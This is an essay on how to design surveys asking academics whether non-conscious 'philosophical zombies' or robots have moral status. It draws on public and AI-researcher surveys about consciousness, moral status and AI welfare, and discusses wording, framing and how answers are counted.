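In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn and colleagues surveyed 1,493 members of the public using direct questions, moral dilemmas and ratings of a range of entities. The main survey, which had the full set of questions, had 1,143 respondents. The team used about 30% of them to explore the data and the other 70% (793 people, according to the abstract of the first version) for a preregistered analysis, meaning one specified in advance. A separate preregistered follow-up with 350 people replicated the main findings. Some respondents were volunteers, and others were paid through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

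Respondents strongly associated consciousness with moral status, but they attributed moral status to some entities they did not regard as conscious and denied it to others they did regard as conscious.

These findings are consistent, because a strong association can have exceptions. Suppose that people make 1,000 judgements about various beings. In 450 they say that a being is conscious and has moral status, in 450 that it has neither, in 50 that it is conscious but lacks moral status, and in 50 that it has moral status but isn't conscious. The correlation between the two attributions would be 0.8, which is very high for a survey. Yet in 10% of the judgements that a being has moral status, people would also say that it isn't conscious, so the correlation wouldn't establish that people think moral status requires consciousness.

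The exceptions are the most relevant responses for zombies, but how to interpret them depends on which beings they concern. Someone who attributes moral status to a river or a tree without thinking it conscious rejects the consciousness requirement, but for a reason unrelated to agency. Someone who does the same for a robot with goals is much closer to the agency view. Either person could also have used a different threshold for each scale, for example by requiring clear evidence before calling a creature conscious but giving it the benefit of the doubt about moral status.

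Hirschhorn and colleagues also found that respondents fell into distinct decision-making profiles, which their individual backgrounds predicted. The abstract doesn't list the profiles or the relevant background characteristics. These differences affect how to interpret the overall result. If 60% of a sample never attributed moral status without consciousness and 40% often did, respondents would on average treat consciousness as unnecessary, though most would treat it as necessary. For a survey of academics, the share of respondents in each profile would be more informative than the average.

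The first version of *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* also reports a test of whether people distinguish the contribution of consciousness from those of cognition and valence, the capacity for good or bad feelings. It concludes that studying how much consciousness contributes to moral status might be more useful than studying whether it is necessary or sufficient. This approach would suit people who think that several things contribute and none is decisive. It would be less helpful for the zombie question, because someone who thinks consciousness makes up 95% of what matters and someone who thinks it makes up all of it would give nearly the same estimates, but opposite answers about whether a zombie has any moral status.

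Hirschhorn and colleagues present their results as evidence about public attitudes, and their data explorer labels responses by how the team recruited each respondent. Neither the explorer's overview nor the abstracts give separate results for people with academic expertise in consciousness or philosophy. Some of the volunteers may be academics, but a few academics in a self-selected group would be weak evidence of what academics in general think.

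### Aliens in a fire

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues combined a forced choice with ratings in three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults. They asked participants to imagine a distant planet where scientists had discovered several alien species, all of which had two eyes and hand-like limbs and lived on space berries. The species came in pairs that differed only in what the scientists had learned about them. In one pair, for instance, only one species could tell apart very similar shades of red.

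Participants read about a pair of species, then heard that a fire had trapped a group of each and that they could save only one group. They then used sliders to rate how conscious each species was. Mazor and colleagues left "conscious" undefined to learn how people apply the word as they already understand it.

The size of one group depended on earlier participants' choices. One species had an additional ability or resembled humans more closely, and it always had ten members in the fire. The first participant in a chain chose between ten of this species and ten of the other. Whenever someone saved this species, the next participant saw one more member of the other species, and whenever someone saved the other species, the next participant saw one fewer of its members. In a long enough chain, the size of the other group fluctuates around the number at which people are equally likely to save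 either group. If that number is 15, participants treat ten of the species with the additional ability or closer resemblance to humans as worth about 15 of the other.

The first experiment had only 50 participants, in five chains of ten, which were too short for the results to stabilize. It covered five aspects of consciousness from research on animals (rich vision, rich feelings, a unified point of view, continuity over time and a sense of self), as well as size, appearance and biology. Each aspect of consciousness increased the number of aliens that participants would sacrifice, as did humanlike blood and DNA, but size and appearance did not. The second experiment had 212 participants in two long chains and tested single findings without the scientists' interpretation.

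| Difference between the species | Number of other aliens worth ten with this feature |
|---|---|
| Tells apart very similar objects | 16.20 |
| Learns to link a light with a treat that comes a second later | 14.63 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.57 |
| DNA made of the same bases as human DNA | 12.18 |
| Eyes side by side rather than one above the other | 11.08 |
| Red blood rather than yellow | 10.89 |
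| Two limbs rather than five | 10.07 |
| Hides after stealing food | 9.72 |

The third experiment was a preregistered repeat of the second, with 390 participants. Every difference again had a significant moral effect except the number of limbs and hiding. In all three experiments, the abilities that most increased perceived consciousness also tended to increase moral worth the most. The exceptions were the two signs of self-awareness. Passing the mirror test raised consciousness ratings more than anything else in the second and third experiments, but it had less effect on rescue choices in the fire than the ability to distinguish shades of red. In the second experiment, hiding after a theft raised a species' consciousness rating by about eight points but did not improve its chance of rescue, perhaps because participants disliked its deceit. A study that collected only ratings would have overstated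 how much self-awareness matters to participants' moral decisions.

These experiments can't show whether the consciousness requirement or the agency view is right, because the abilities that suggest agency also made the aliens seem more conscious. In the first experiment, some aliens kept a tool for later use or waited for fruit to ripen. Participants rated them about 11 points more conscious than aliens that did neither, and treated ten of the planning aliens as worth 13.6 of the others. They might have valued the planning itself or the consciousness they inferred from it. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to describe aliens that make plans but feel nothing.

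It is unclear whether beliefs about consciousness caused the moral choices. Participants who saved the aliens with humanlike biology rated them as more conscious than the others, while participants who let them die saw no difference. People may care about humanlike biology because it suggests consciousness. But religious convictions might lead someone both to favour humanlike beings and to think them conscious, or participants might have adjusted their ratings afterwards to justify letting a group die. Mazor and colleagues tested in a further preregistered experiment whether beliefs about consciousness explain the moral effect of humanlike biology, and found no evidence that they do.

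Using the same staircase for zombies would be risky. Suppose 60% of academics would save ten humans from a fire over any number of zombies, while 40% count a zombie as equal to a human and would save the larger group. The number of zombies would rise by an average of 0.2 per respondent, reaching about 30 after 100 respondents. This could be misread as showing that academics value one human as much as three zombies, when none of them do. The method works when people weigh lives on roughly the same scale, and academics may not do that with zombies.

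### Accepting that a zombie feels nothing

None of the species in these experiments was a zombie. The aliens received average consciousness ratings of 76 out of 100 in the first experiment and 72 in the second, with a peak at 100, although participants knew little more about them than what they ate and how they did on a few tests. If being able to tell shades of red apart makes a creature seem more conscious, a being that falls in love, writes poems and complains of headaches will seem fully conscious. A survey can state that a zombie isn't conscious, but respondents have to keep that in mind while every other detail in the description suggests that it is.

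Respondents who don't fully believe that the zombies lack consciousness will give misleading answers to forced choices. Suppose someone thinks that only conscious beings matter, but also that there is a 5% chance the zombies in the question have experiences. She would save one human over five zombies, because the zombies' combined expected value to her is a quarter of a human's. She would save 21 zombies over one human, and certainly a planet of zombies over a chicken. Her answers would look like those of someone who grants zombies partial moral status, even though she thinks beings without consciousness have none.

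A vivid forced choice will tend to produce too much sympathy for zombies, because it describes behaviour that might suggest experience. A direct question about "a being without consciousness" avoids this problem but will tend to produce too little sympathy, since respondents may imagine a stone or a thermostat and deny moral status to something much simpler than a zombie.

Researchers could check whether respondents accepted the scenario by asking them afterwards how likely they think it is that the being was conscious, much as Mazor and colleagues did with their sliders. But excluding everyone who gave a figure above zero would leave a sample with unusual views about the mind. It would remove many functionalists, for example, because they can't accept that an exact functional duplicate of a human feels nothing. It would be better to report both groups' answers.

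### Comparing academics with the public

The public may find it harder than academics to accept that a capable being feels nothing. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey that asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers the same questions. Most of the adults thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. None of the listed abilities got this answer from a majority of the researchers. Many members of the public would therefore see a zombie therapist as a contradiction. If they were more willing than academics to save one, this might only show that they were less willing to believe it was a zombie.

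The two groups were close on other questions. On average, the public said they would need to be 62% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and the researchers said 60%. Both groups were divided on whether people should protect the welfare of AI systems for the systems' own sake, even when the systems were stipulated to have subjective experience, and the groups did not differ significantly. The questions did not cover the moral status of systems without subjective experience.

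Both groups saw the same questions in the same month, so differences in wording or timing can't explain the gaps between them. That is the main advantage of a direct comparison, and nobody has made one for zombies. Hirschhorn and colleagues asked the public direct questions, but there are no comparable answers from academics. Comparing their finding with Levy's remark about philosophers doesn't show that the public is more open to zombies having moral status. Levy claims only that most philosophers think consciousness makes at least a large contribution to moral status, and the strong association that Hirschhorn's team found suggests that the public may well agree.

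AI researchers are also a poor substitute for academics who study consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* notes that both of its groups may understand mental capacities differently from specialists in the science and philosophy of mind, and recommends surveying those specialists. Its sample was 6.2% of the researchers invited, and respondents received the equivalent of $50. The invitation said only that the survey was related to AI, which should have made it less likely to attract people with a special interest in consciousness. A survey of philosophers about zombies could also describe its topic only in general terms when inviting people.

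If a comparison found a gap between philosophers and the public, it would not show that studying philosophy caused it, since people with certain intuitions may be more likely to become philosophers. The two groups may also disagree about the nature of consciousness, which bears on views about zombies. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), participants generally regarded digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. Researchers would therefore want to compare physicalist philosophers with physicalist members of the public, and dualists with dualists. Surveying philosophy students at the start and end of their degrees would help to show whether training changes their views.

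A gap between philosophers' and the public's answers would not show who was right. *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* compares laypeople's beliefs about animals with those of experts, who know more about how animals behave. Philosophers would have no such advantage with zombies, because the question includes all the relevant facts. They might have thought harder about the arguments, and they might have noticed that answers about the planet of zombies depend on caution as well as conviction. But if they share a habit of imagining a zombie's mind as dark and therefore empty, as Shepherd suspects many people do, their agreement would be no better evidence than the public's.

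## How definitions in the question change the answer

Researchers who ask academics directly about zombies have to say what a zombie lacks and what it still has, and choose a moral term and a verb. Each choice can change the answers even if respondents' opinions stay the same. Philosophers with identical views may answer differently because they read different versions of the question, and those who all answer yes may still disagree.

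### The being

According to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about half of philosophers think that a being physically identical to a human but without consciousness could not exist. If asked whether such a being would have moral status, they might answer as if it could exist, the way people judge characters in novels. They might also say no because it could not exist, or decline to answer. A yes-or-no question would hide these differences.

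In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers admit that "conceivable", in their first survey's zombie question, could mean conceivable at first sight or on ideal reflection. They also point out that someone could think a single zombie possible but not a whole world of them, for example because they think experience depends partly on a being's surroundings. Most people associate the word "zombie" with films about the mindless dead.

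Kagan's robots avoid the argument about physical duplicates because they are made of metal and evolved naturally on their own planet. Kagan stipulates that science is correct to say they have no experience, and most physicalists could accept this. Readers still find the stipulation hard to keep in mind. In an online discussion of the case, one person said that the robots would probably be conscious and that the opposite was hard to entertain. Another leaned towards dissecting the small robot if its mother definitely had no experience, but would have wanted an extremely strong assurance of this if she pleaded like a human. A third person and his wife were both happy to dissect it.

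A few online comments can't show how common each reaction is, but the first two people were responding to the chance that the robots felt something, not to their agency.

Researchers could make the lack of experience more believable by explaining it. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the being also represents itself as being in that state, so robots that never represented their own mental states would have no experience. But then the robot mother could hardly tell the scientist that she wanted her child to live, because she would not know that she wanted anything. The explanation would make the robots less like humans, and so less like zombies.

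Another participant in the discussion suggested the human case of pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Suppose a child with this condition has learned to scream and plead like other children. This child and an ordinary one both need surgery, and there is only enough painkiller for one. It seems clear that the ordinary child should get it. People may accept this more readily than they accept that the robot mother feels no anguish, even though Kagan stipulates that she feels none and a diagnosis of asymbolia could be wrong. But the cases differ in one important way, because the child only pretends to mind the pain, while the robot mother really is trying to save her child.

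Calling the being a robot also brings in people's attitudes to machines, and some respondents might deny moral status even to a machine that felt pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the survey of AI researchers and US adults by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, helps to separate the two issues. The AI researchers surveyed had published at leading AI venues, and 78% worked in academia, many of them as PhD students. Respondents rated how far they agreed that society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. The table shows the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

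| Group to protect | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 96% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 90% | 91% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 47% | 49% |
| AI systems with subjective experience | 46% | 43% |
| AI systems without subjective experience | 12% | 22% |

The last row comes close to the zombie question, but the item didn't mention goals or relationships, so respondents may have pictured something as simple as a spam filter. Both groups were much more likely to support protecting AI systems with subjective experience than those without it. Even so, fewer than half of either group supported protecting the systems that had it, so much of the resistance to protecting the others may apply to any AI system. Respondents also saw both kinds of system in the same list, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

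### What the being lacks

A survey could say that philosophical zombies lack consciousness, sentience, feelings or subjective experience. Early in their survey, Dreksler and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent the word "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency" and asked which of eight capacities it requires. One was subjective experience, described as being capable of "having experiences that feel like something from a single point of view".

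Among AI researchers, 53% thought that consciousness requires subjective experience and 55% thought that sentience does, compared with 51% and 49% of the public. Many philosophers use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so they would expect nearly everyone to say that consciousness requires it. Far more respondents, 79% of AI researchers and 88% of the public, thought that consciousness requires self-awareness.

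Dreksler's team offers three possible explanations. Respondents may understand the words differently from philosophers of mind, the descriptions may not have conveyed the intended ideas, or respondents may not have thought about them deeply enough.

Answers to a question about a "non-conscious" being can mean the opposite of what they seem to if respondents define consciousness differently. Someone who thinks consciousness requires self-awareness might call a creature non-conscious even though it feels pain, and then say that a non-conscious being can have moral status because its pain matters. A researcher would record them as rejecting the view that moral status requires consciousness, when they may think that nothing matters without experience. Someone who thinks consciousness consists of perceiving the world and knowing about oneself might count a humanlike zombie as conscious, so a question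 that calls it non-conscious would make no sense to them.

If poor descriptions were the problem, adding a definition may not be enough. Researchers would also have to test the definition, perhaps by asking people to apply it to a dreaming person, a patient under anaesthesia and a thermostat. If the problem was that respondents didn't think hard enough, a longer definition could make things worse, and checking that they understood a short one would be better.

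The results give some indication of which explanation is right. The public's answers differed significantly between the three words for seven of the eight capacities. The exception was subjective experience, which 45% thought agency requires, almost as many as thought consciousness requires it. Inattentive people would probably have failed to distinguish between the words for the other capacities too, so it seems more likely that the public misunderstood "subjective experience". Only 27% of AI researchers thought agency requires subjective experience, so they did distinguish between the words. That makes it more likely that the researchers who didn't think consciousness requires it use the word "consciousness" differently. Specialists in consciousness would presumably be closer to philosophical usage, but a survey of academics in general would include many people like these AI researchers.

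For the rest of the survey, the team defined subjective experience more fully as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. Respondents could reopen the definition wherever the term appeared. Researchers studying zombies could use the same approach.

"Sentience" is a worse word to use in the survey question than "consciousness" because it is more ambiguous. Chalmers notes that writers sometimes use it to mean only responsiveness to sensory input. A zombie is sentient in that sense, so a respondent who understood the word that way and was asked about a being without sentience would have to imagine something that didn't react to light or touch.

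A being "without feelings" could be one of Chalmers's Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel good or bad. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the view that moral status requires consciousness, would grant such a being full moral status.

Emphasising pain may also change whether people believe such a being will exist. AI researchers gave a median probability of 70% that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2100, but 40% for a "suffering sentient" system able to experience pain, although the definition of subjective experience had also mentioned pain. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that answers may be sensitive to such framing, but they did not randomly assign the two wordings. The question about suffering also came near the end of the survey, which may explain part of the gap. In a zombie survey, respondents would probably find it easier to believe in a robot that can't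 suffer than in one with no experience at all, but a robot that can't suffer might still be conscious.

### What it still has

Respondents also gave different weight to desires, goals, agency and emotions. Dreksler's team asked how much various capacities contribute to an entity deserving at least some moral consideration for its own sake. The table gives the shares of respondents who answered "a great deal" and "not at all".

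| Capacity | AI researchers: a great deal / not at all | US public: a great deal / not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Having and experiencing emotions | 41% / 6% | 44% / 11% |
| Positive or negative experiences | 41% / 5% | 39% / 10% |
| Subjective experience | 30% / 6% | 33% / 8% |
| Having and acting on desires and preferences | 22% / 16% | 28% / 11% |
| Achieving goals in a wide variety of environments | 14% / 31% | 25% / 14% |

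AI researchers were about twice as likely to give no moral weight to achieving goals as to give none to desires. They could therefore be less inclined to grant a zombie moral status if a survey describes it as achieving its goals rather than as having desires. The wording would probably matter less for the public.

About 82% of the AI researchers thought that desires contribute at least slightly to moral status, while only 12% would protect AI systems without subjective experience. These answers are consistent if the researchers assumed that such systems have no desires, or if they think that desires count only in a being that can also feel.

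Listing emotions among the zombie's capacities would conflict with its lack of consciousness, because the description that respondents saw included experiencing emotions. Mogensen thinks emotions can occur without experience, but a respondent who disagrees would have to ignore either the emotions or the lack of consciousness. Researchers could instead describe states that affect behaviour the way fear or affection does.

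The word "desires" can cause the same difficulty. According to Chalmers, some philosophers, including Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies, hold that wanting something requires feeling pleasure or satisfaction at getting it, or perhaps at the prospect. If they are right, zombies have no desires. Chalmers separates desires based on feeling, such as wanting a meal because one will enjoy it, from desires based on judging that something is important, such as wanting to advance science. On a standard functionalist account, a zombie could have the second kind. Respondents told only that a zombie has "desires" must decide for themselves which kind is meant.

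### The moral term

Many academics outside philosophy won't know the term "moral status", and plainer alternatives differ in what they require. "Matters to some degree" requires little, and people who think trees matter would accept it for a zombie. Someone who thinks a zombie benefits when its desires are fulfilled would agree that it "has welfare", even if they doubt that this benefit gives anyone a reason to act. "Can be wronged" requires more. Someone might think it bad to destroy a rare orchid for no reason, but deny that this wrongs the orchid.

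Adding "for its own sake" to the question doesn't solve the problem. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about half of each group agreed that society should protect the welfare of corporations for their own sake. Neither corporations nor rivers have experiences, so taken literally, these answers and those about the environment would mean that most people don't think moral status requires consciousness. But it is doubtful that so many people think a company matters in the way a dog does. They may have been thinking of its employees and customers, or of nature's importance to people and animals.

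People can also disagree about what moral status involves. When Dreksler's team described an AI system that respondents were confident had subjective experience, 57% of AI researchers thought it should have legal protection from harm, 43% thought it should be respected and treated the same as other people, and 29% thought it should have some civil and political rights. A respondent who associates moral status with political rights will be slower to grant it than one who associates it with protection from harm.

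### "Could" and "would"

"Could a zombie have moral status?" has at least two meanings. It can mean "Is moral status without consciousness possible in principle?" or "For all you know, might a zombie have moral status?" Someone who is 90% sure that zombies lack moral status can answer yes to the second question and no to "Would a zombie have moral status?"

The word "would" also lets respondents who think zombies are impossible say what would follow if one existed. But on the standard analysis, any conditional about an impossible situation is trivially true. Such a respondent who accepts this analysis might therefore agree both that a zombie would have moral status and that it would not.

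There is some evidence that small changes of this kind affect answers. While developing their first survey, Bourget and Chalmers tried different wordings of the trolley problem, in which turning a trolley kills one person instead of five. They report that answers leaned even further towards not turning it when the question was explicitly about what is permissible rather than what one ought to do. They give no figures, and the direction is surprising, because anyone who thinks you ought to turn the trolley must also think it is permissible. Their report is therefore better evidence that wording affects answers than of the direction of the effect.

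### What respondents read first

Earlier questions can change how people understand later ones. Dreksler and colleagues asked about moral consideration only after respondents had read the fuller definition and answered questions about AI and subjective experience. They think the survey's topic probably influenced these answers. A respondent who has just spent ten minutes on subjective experience may well give it more weight than one who has just read about autonomy. Researchers could test for this by asking a random half of the sample about zombies first and the rest last.

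Details in a story can also have a large effect. Dreksler's team asked people to imagine working for a technology company whose largest AI model may have subjective experience. Of the AI researchers given no further detail, 54% supported the project, compared with 22% of those randomly assigned a version in which the company had no safeguards against painful experiences. The added sentence gave respondents new information, so the difference is not purely an effect of wording. Kagan's pleading mother, however, is an added detail that provides no information about whether the small robot matters. Researchers could include her in only half the questionnaires to measure her effect.

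### Counting the answers

A yes-or-no format forces undecided people to guess or skip the question. An agreement scale gives them a middle option, but it is unclear what choosing that option means. When asked about protecting AI systems without subjective experience, 15% of AI researchers and 21% of the public neither agreed nor disagreed. They might have had no opinion or thought the answer depends on the system. Only 2% of the researchers and 4% of the public chose "I don't know". Counting only people who took a side would raise agreement from 12% to 14% among AI researchers and from 22% to 29% among the public.

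Probabilities show how confident people are, but someone who finds the question incoherent has no probability to give. Bourget and Chalmers offered "other" options partly so that respondents could call a question problematic. In the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered the zombie question fell under "other", so how researchers treat such answers can greatly affect the results.

Suppose 100 academics are asked whether a zombie could have moral status. Thirty say yes, 40 say no, 20 are unsure, and 10 reject the premise.

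| How the researchers count | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (100 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Leaving out those who reject the premise (90) | 33% | 44% |
| Leaving out those who reject the premise or are unsure (70) | 43% | 57% |
| Counting those who reject the premise as "no" (100) | 30% | 50% |

A newspaper could accurately report either that 57% of academics with an opinion deny that zombies could have moral status or that 60% of all the academics surveyed did not deny it. The second figure includes academics who had no opinion.

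The people who reject the premise may also differ from the other respondents. If all 10 reject it because they think physical duplicates without consciousness are impossible, but would grant moral status to a non-conscious robot, then asking about a robot would give 40 yeses and 40 noes. Researchers should therefore publish all four totals and ask people why they reject the premise.

### Two versions of the question

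A poor version might read:

> Do you agree that a philosophical zombie, which has goals and emotions like a human but is not conscious, could have moral status? Yes / No

A better version is longer:

Whether respondents say a philosophical zombie has moral status may depend on how the question defines both terms. A survey could describe a metal robot that makes long-term plans, revises them when they fail, and helps robots it has worked with for years, even at a cost to itself. The question would specify that the robot has no subjective experience, so it feels no pain or pleasure and has no experience of seeing, hearing or thinking. It could then ask whether the robot matters for its own sake, meaning that there is a moral reason to treat it well that doesn't depend on its usefulness to others or on how others feel about it. Respondents could answer no, yes but less than an ordinary human,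 yes as much as an ordinary human, or undecided, or they could reject the description and explain why. Those who accepted it could also estimate the probability that the robot matters for its own sake. Some respondents may suspect that the robot has experience despite the description, so the survey could ask how likely they thought this was while answering. Asking the same questions about a robot that behaves the same way but has subjective experience, and about a wild tree, would help show how respondents apply the definition of moral status.

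The better version drops "Do you agree", which invites people to say yes. It replaces the zombie with a robot, so physicalists don't have to imagine something they think is impossible. It spells out what the robot lacks, because "not conscious" could mean that it has no self-awareness, and "no feelings" could mean only that it has no emotions. It also describes what the robot does without mentioning desires or emotions, since some respondents think these require experience. Researchers who want to test the agency view could then ask whether the robot wants anything.

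The reworded question replaces "moral status" with "matters for its own sake", defined to exclude usefulness and other people's feelings. It also replaces "could" with "does", so that respondents can't answer yes merely because they are uncertain. The answer options separate partial from full moral status, and uncertainty from rejection of the premise. The probability question measures how certain people are when they answer no.

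Respondents who would protect only the robot with subjective experience probably accept the consciousness requirement, while those who would protect neither robot may simply object to machines. The question about the tree helps distinguish people who think agency matters from people who think nearly everything in nature matters. The last question identifies respondents who didn't believe the description.

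Adding definitions to the question has drawbacks. Bourget and Chalmers kept their own labels short because longer explanations tend to favour one side and clarified questions call for further clarification. Some philosophers will say that nothing without experience can make plans, and others that a robot like the one described would have to be conscious. Bourget and Chalmers tested about 40 questions in three rounds before settling on 30. Researchers could test the long question in the same way, then randomly assign some respondents to the short one to measure how much the wording changes the answers.
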